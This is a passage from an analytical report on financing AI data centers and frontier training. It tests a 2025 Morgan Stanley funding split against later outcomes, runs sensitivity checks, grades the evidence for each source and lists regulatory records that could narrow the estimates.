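The argument that outside money is important rests on growth, because companies use outside money to pay for the last dollar of capex once operating cash runs out. Amazon's $42.4 billion shortfall in the year to September 2026 was 20% of its capex, but 45% of the growth in its purchases. Aldasoro and colleagues argued in January that the scale of planned AI investment would require companies to change how they finance it. Hepp finds that the newest financing extends well beyond the hyperscalers' balance sheets. On this view, an average of 40% understates how much lenders affect the pace of construction.

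Skeptics reply that companies would switch lenders or pay their shareholders less. In the 2025 forecasts behind the Morgan Stanley split, the hyperscalers' shareholder payouts and leftover cash total $1.25 trillion over four years. That is more than all the credit in the split, so the companies could in principle have replaced every lender with their own money.

That argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Capex has grown much faster than those forecasts assumed, and three of the four largest hyperscalers had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet has already stopped its buybacks, so it cannot free up more cash by cutting them.

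The evidence that borrowers switch lenders is better. The FSB lists tighter bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis as one reason private credit grew. In 2013, US regulators warned banks against making very risky corporate loans. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later found that banks cut back on these loans, other lenders took over much of the business, and those lenders borrowed more from banks. Two of the three agencies that issued the warning withdrew it in December 2025.

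A rule that covers banks' loans to credit funds as well as their direct loans would be harder to avoid. Bond funds, insurers and foreign investors could still provide financing, at least to borrowers with good credit.

An analyst can calculate the possible effect of new rules by assuming a replacement rate, the share of lost lending that borrowers replace from other sources. Morgan Stanley's figure of $800 billion for private credit averages $200 billion a year, out of $725 billion of annual spending. Suppose new rules cut that lending by a quarter, or $50 billion. If borrowers replaced 80% of the lost money, spending would fall by $10 billion, or 1.4%. If they replaced only 20%, it would fall by $40 billion, or 5.5%. No one has measured the replacement rate for AI lending, so an estimate should include both results.

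The rate would certainly differ between borrowers. Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand, could have bought the chips in its $35 billion vehicle outright, though it would then have had less for later computing. Oracle and CoreWeave have fewer alternatives to borrowing, and OpenAI relies on both companies.

The skeptics are therefore probably right about total AI spending, at least while bond and share markets remain open. Those who stress outside money have the stronger case about developers that rent from heavily indebted providers. A limit on lending would hurt those developers most, and Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft could buy some of the chips and power that their rivals gave up. The limit might reduce frontier training only slightly while shifting more of it to the companies that depend least on lenders.

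## Testing an estimate and finding its weakest parts

In a finished breakdown, a guess looks as solid as a percentage from audited accounts. An analyst can find the weak figures by comparing older forecasts with what has happened since, and by changing each assumption to see how much the result changes. Morgan Stanley's July 2025 split is worth testing because other authors have often reused it and almost half of its four-year period has passed.

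### Old forecasts against outcomes

Patkar and colleagues expected hyperscalers to add $200 billion of bonds from 2025 to 2028. The companies sold about $120 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026, passing the four-year figure within 18 months. *Big Tech's AI Borrowing Binge Hits Record Levels* (Prior, 2026) also gives $194 billion, for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle up to early August, but this is probably the same count rather than independent confirmation.

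Those figures are gross sales, while the forecast was for net new debt, after repayments. CFi.CN's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建* (2026), a Chinese news report, says hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024. This net increase may include some loans as well as bonds, but it is also above the forecast, by over 80%, with two years still to go.

Patkar and colleagues also counted mainly dollar bonds. The same four companies borrowed $93 billion in the US investment-grade market in 2025, according to a Bloomberg guide to AI debt carried by Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication. CFi.CN lists $158 billion for them in 2026, but it probably leaves out some bonds, because others count more than that for the first half alone. Even these two low figures add up to $251 billion.

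The capex forecast missed by a similar margin. Patkar and colleagues forecast almost $1.6 trillion over four years, starting at just over $300 billion in 2025. Steady growth of about 20% a year would produce that total, which implies $660 billion for 2025 and 2026 combined. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent $416 billion in 2025 and plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026.

| | Forecast in July 2025 | Outcome or latest forecast |
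|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' net new bonds, 2025–28 | $200 billion | $365 billion of added debt by late 2026 |
| Securitized debt, 2025 | $17 billion | About $27 billion |
| Hyperscaler capex, 2025–26 | About $660 billion, if growth was steady | About $1.15 trillion |
| Hyperscalers' operating cash flow, 2025–28 | $2.9 trillion | About $3.3 trillion, if 2028 only matches 2027 |

The last row combines the four companies' $580 billion for 2025 with the $1 trillion that Morgan Stanley now expects for 2027, as 董 reports. Steady growth between those years would put 2026 at about $760 billion. On these figures, the cash-flow forecast was only about 15% too low. On the same basis, capex would reach $3.5 trillion, more than twice the forecast.

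### What the misses reveal about the method

The companies have earned roughly what Morgan Stanley expected, but they have spent far more on construction and been much more willing to borrow. Patkar and colleagues had also expected companies to wait for lower interest rates. Bond yields were around 5% at the time, but Meta has since sold bonds at 7.35%. Patkar and colleagues had set aside a calculation of how much the companies could borrow without endangering their credit ratings, which would have been a better guide.

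Later forecasts have also risen. By early 2026 Morgan Stanley expected hyperscalers and their joint ventures to borrow $250–300 billion in that year alone, according to Carrier Management, and the bank later forecast $400 billion for hyperscalers and related companies. When every revision is upward, the method is probably biased toward low estimates, and an analyst should allow for another upward revision.

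In Morgan Stanley's podcast *Why Credit Is Core to AI Expansion* (2025), a month after the report, the strategist Vishy Tirupattur said the team was "not too wedded to the specific size estimates". But Patkar used the low bond figure in an argument about risk. Investors had compared AI with the telecom boom of the 1990s, and Patkar replied that telecom companies had borrowed heavily on their own balance sheets, while corporate debt would be "actually a pretty small number" this time. Patkar's point about corporate debt no longer holds, though the hyperscalers still have much stronger credit than the telecom companies had.

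The private credit figure has a deeper problem, because it comes from subtraction. Running the method on 2025 alone shows how much this matters:

- **With the forecasts:** $493 billion of total spending − $300 billion of hyperscaler capex − $17 billion of securitized debt leaves $176 billion. Private credit gets 70%, or $123 billion, which is 25% of spending.
- **With the outcomes:** $493 billion − $416 billion − $27 billion leaves $50 billion. Private credit gets $35 billion, or 7%.

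The estimate falls by almost three quarters even though there is no new information about private lending. The second version also keeps the original $493 billion total, which comes from a model. If actual spending was higher, as seems likely from the capex figures, the remainder would grow again. An analyst who updates one of these numbers has to update the other.

Bank lending raises doubts about the 70/30 division itself. Carrier Management reports that borrowers signed about $170 billion of data-center project loans in 2025, 57% more than in 2024, and that banks are usually the first lenders. Morgan Stanley's split allows only $350 billion over four years for bank loans, private equity, venture capital and governments combined. Developers draw construction loans gradually, so less than $170 billion reached builders that year, and banks pass some of the debt to other investors. Still,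 the split probably underestimates bank lending and overestimates private credit.

### Changing one assumption at a time

A sensitivity test changes one assumption at a time and records how far the result moves. This one starts from the original split, in which private credit funds 28% of spending and credit of all kinds funds 40%. It treats the 40% as the reachable share, although regulators have only disclosure powers over part of it. It also assumes at first that frontier training has the same funders as data centers in general.

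The arithmetic for each change is short:

- **Total spending:** At $3.5 trillion, the remainder is $3.5 − 1.6 − 0.15 = $1.75 trillion. Private credit gets 70% of that, or $1.225 trillion, which is 35% of spending. At $2.3 trillion, the same steps give 17%.
- **70/30 division:** Half of the $1.15 trillion remainder is $575 billion, or 20% of spending. Nine tenths is $1.035 trillion, or 36%.
- **Training share:** Hyperscalers spend $1.6 trillion and everyone else $1.3 trillion. Suppose 20% of each supports frontier training. If the second figure is really 10%, the outside part supplies $0.13 trillion of $0.45 trillion, or 29% of training. Private lenders fund 62% of the outside part, so they fund 18% of training. If the figure is 30%, they fund 34%.
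- **Look-through:** If banks supplied a third of private credit funds' money, moving that part to a bank row leaves 28% × 67% = 19%.
- **Chinese weight:** If Chinese developers do 20% of frontier training, without private credit or any lender that US, EU or British regulators can reach, the two shares fall to 28% × 80% = 22% and 40% × 80% = 32%.
- **Bonds:** Debt growth of $365 billion in about 23 months would come to $760 billion over four years. With the other $950 billion of credit, that is 59% of spending.
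- **Attribution rule:** If operating cash pays for capex first, the forecast cash covers all of the hyperscalers' capex and bonds pay for none of it. Credit falls to $950 billion, or 33%.

The table ranks the assumptions by their effect on private credit. The figures in brackets are the differences, in percentage points, between the low and high results.

| Assumption | Range tried | Where the range comes from | Private credit, from 28% | Reachable share, from 40% |
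|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $2.3–3.5 trillion | Assumed, about a fifth either way | 17–35% (18) | 32–45% (13) |
| 70/30 division | 50/50 to 90/10 | Assumed | 20–36% (16) | 32–48% (16) |
| Training share of outside spending | 10–30% | Assumed | 18–34% (16) | 30–46% (16) |
| Look-through to banks | None to 33% | Modelled from FSB figures | 19–28% (9) | 40% (0) |
| Chinese weight | 0–20% | Assumed | 22–28% (6) | 32–40% (8) |
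| Bonds | $200–760 billion | Recent debt growth, extended | 28% (0) | 40–59% (19) |
| Attribution rule | Capex first, or subtraction | Two methods in use | 28% (0) | 33–40% (7) |

An analyst trying to improve the estimate of the private credit share should start with the total, the 70/30 division and the training share. Bonds matter most for the reachable share, but more precise bond data would not improve the private credit estimate, which doesn't depend on bonds.

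The ranking of the inputs depends on their ranges, most of which are assumptions, so a useful check is to raise each input by 10%. Raising the total adds 3.8 percentage points to private credit's share. Raising the 70% in the division to 77% adds 2.8 points, and raising the outside training share from 20% to 22% adds 1.5. The total still has the largest effect, but the training share now matters much less than the division. The training share's real effect is probably even smaller, because outside lenders often finance a building that a hyperscaler fills with its own chips, so the two kinds of spending support the same training.

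Some assumptions also move together, so changing only one can move the estimate in the wrong direction. If total spending rises by $500 billion and nothing else changes, private credit's share rises from 28% to 34%. If hyperscalers do all of the extra spending, the remainder stays at $1.15 trillion and private credit's share falls to 24%. Spending since 2025 looks more like the second case.

Newer data can change the ranking too. On Bahure's figures for 2026, switching the attribution rule to capex first lowers credit's share of spending by 22 percentage points, three times as much as in the table, because companies now sell many more bonds. That would make the choice of rule one of the most important assumptions for the reachable share.

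Regulators can still reach any money that moves from private credit to banks under the 70/30 test, so the reachable share should fall by less than the table shows. The table also understates the importance of look-through, which leaves the 40% unchanged but largely determines how much of that money bank supervisors could limit. The definition of reach matters more than any of the tested assumptions, because changing it can move the result from 5% to 52% with the same funding data.

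### How good the evidence is for each source

The grades below are judgments of the best public evidence for the total amount from each source. A well-supported total can still give an unreliable percentage.

| Source | Best evidence | Grade | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company cash | Audited annual accounts | Strong | Which spending it paid for |
| Corporate bonds | Records of individual sales | Strong | What the money bought |
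| Public shares | Company filings | Strong | What the money bought |
| Securitized debt | Deal documents | Fair | How much only repaid construction loans |
| Bank project loans | Commercial deal databases | Fair | How much borrowers have drawn, and who now holds it |
| Venture and supplier investment | Announcements and a few prospectuses | Mixed | How much went to computing |
| Private credit | Database labels and personal estimates | Weak | Missing deals, and borrowers that buy no chips |
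| Sovereign funds | Announcements | Weak | Money invested through other funds |
| Chinese state money | One bank's forecast | Weak | Whether the government spent it |
| Morgan Stanley's "other capital" | 30% of a remainder | Guesswork | Everything |

An estimate becomes less reliable with each added assumption. Amazon reports its total capex in its accounts, but the AI portion is an estimate, and the share that supported frontier training is a second estimate. The final percentage for frontier training can't be more reliable than that second estimate, even if the accounts are accurate.

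All five Morgan Stanley percentages were forecasts, so none would get a strong grade. The two weakest rows, private credit and other capital, make up 40% of the total.

Even a careful survey of actual borrowing can be internally inconsistent. Carrier Management puts AI-related debt in 2025 at a minimum of $200 billion and says this is probably a large undercount. Its own figures for the four companies' bonds, junk bonds for new data centers, project loans, securitizations and Meta's Hyperion campus add up to about $324 billion. Some of these debts may refinance or overlap with others, but $200 billion is clearly too low to use as a total.

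### Records that could narrow the ranges

Much of the missing information already exists in reports to regulators. Some of these are public, but none has a box for frontier AI.

| Record | What it covers | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| US bank holding companies' accounts (Form FR Y-9C) | Each company's balance sheet and income, with loans by broad type | The public |
| Large US banks' stress-test data (Form FR Y-14Q) | Individual business and property loans | Bank supervisors |
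| US insurers' investment schedules | Each bond, with its cost, and stakes in private funds | The public, sometimes for a fee |
| Mutual fund holdings (Form N-PORT) | Each security a fund owns | The public, for the end of each quarter |
| Business development companies' accounts | Each loan, with its borrower and value | The public |
| Private fund reports (Form PF) | A fund's size, borrowing and types of investor | The SEC and other federal authorities |
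| Notes to company accounts | Debt, leases, guarantees and purchase commitments | The public |

The Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector* takes its bank capital figures from the first of these forms. That form can show that a bank is lending more to other financial companies, but not that one of those borrowers financed a data center. The loan-by-loan stress-test data come much closer, because a supervisor could match borrowers' names against a list of data-center projects and find out how much banks have lent to each one. Publishing only the total would protect individual customers, and that figure would do more than any other single record to replace the 70/30 assumption.

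The Federal Reserve's $680 billion count leaves out many private placements, a market where, according to Carrier Management, insurers are the main lenders. An analyst could fill this gap by searching insurers' schedules for the names of data-center vehicles and adding up what the insurers paid.

The same approach works for a single deal. Beignet, the vehicle that borrowed for Meta's Louisiana campus, issued $27.3 billion of debt. Suppose insurers' schedules listed $7 billion of it and mutual fund reports another $9 billion, measured by the amount owed rather than market price. Those records would identify the holders of $16 billion, or 59%. Pension funds, foreign investors and others would hold the remaining $11.3 billion. The $7 billion and $9 billion are invented, but anyone with access to the reports could do the real calculation. The reports should cover the same date, since a bond sold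 between two dates could be counted twice.

Estimates of private credit are harder to check. Chicago Booth notes that many vehicles lending to software companies disclose their portfolios, while much of the financing of AI infrastructure is far less visible. Business development companies list their loans, but large private funds report only to regulators, on Form PF, which doesn't normally name each borrower. The form does show how much a fund has borrowed and what kinds of investor it has, which could narrow the look-through range. An authority with access to both Form PF and bank loan data could check the funds' reported borrowing against the banks' reported lending.

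The Bank of England may publish something useful sooner. It plans an update on its private-markets exercise in early 2027 and a full report in the second quarter, according to EconoTimes. However, the results may not show data centers separately.

Notes to company accounts are the best public source on leases and guarantees, and they can show when a company has money at risk in a vehicle it doesn't report as its own. They would be more useful for attributing company spending if they also stated how much capex went to AI and linked large borrowings to projects, but few companies are likely to volunteer those details.

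No financial record would determine the training share, because only developers and their cloud providers know how much computing goes to training. MiniMax and Z.ai have already disclosed their R&D computing costs, so a similar disclosure by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is practical. It would also provide a common measure for comparing Chinese and American developers, which is needed to set the Chinese weight in the estimate.

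### Questions for any published percentage

- What is it a percentage of: one year's construction, or all the debt still owed?
- Which numbers did someone count, and which one did the author get by subtraction?
- What happens to the percentage if the largest input rises by a tenth? An author who hasn't tried this may not know which assumption produced the result.
- Did the money pay for a building or a chip that year, or did it repay an old loan, stay in the bank or exist only as a promise?
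- When did the author make the estimate, and in which direction have that author's earlier forecasts missed?
- Does a second source confirm it with its own data? Two articles that both give $194 billion may have copied the same count.
- Does it describe all AI spending or frontier training, and who decided how much computing was training?
- If the claim is that regulators can reach the money, which regulator does it mean, and could that regulator stop the deal or only read about it?
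- Would the publisher earn fees or attract investors if readers believed the number?
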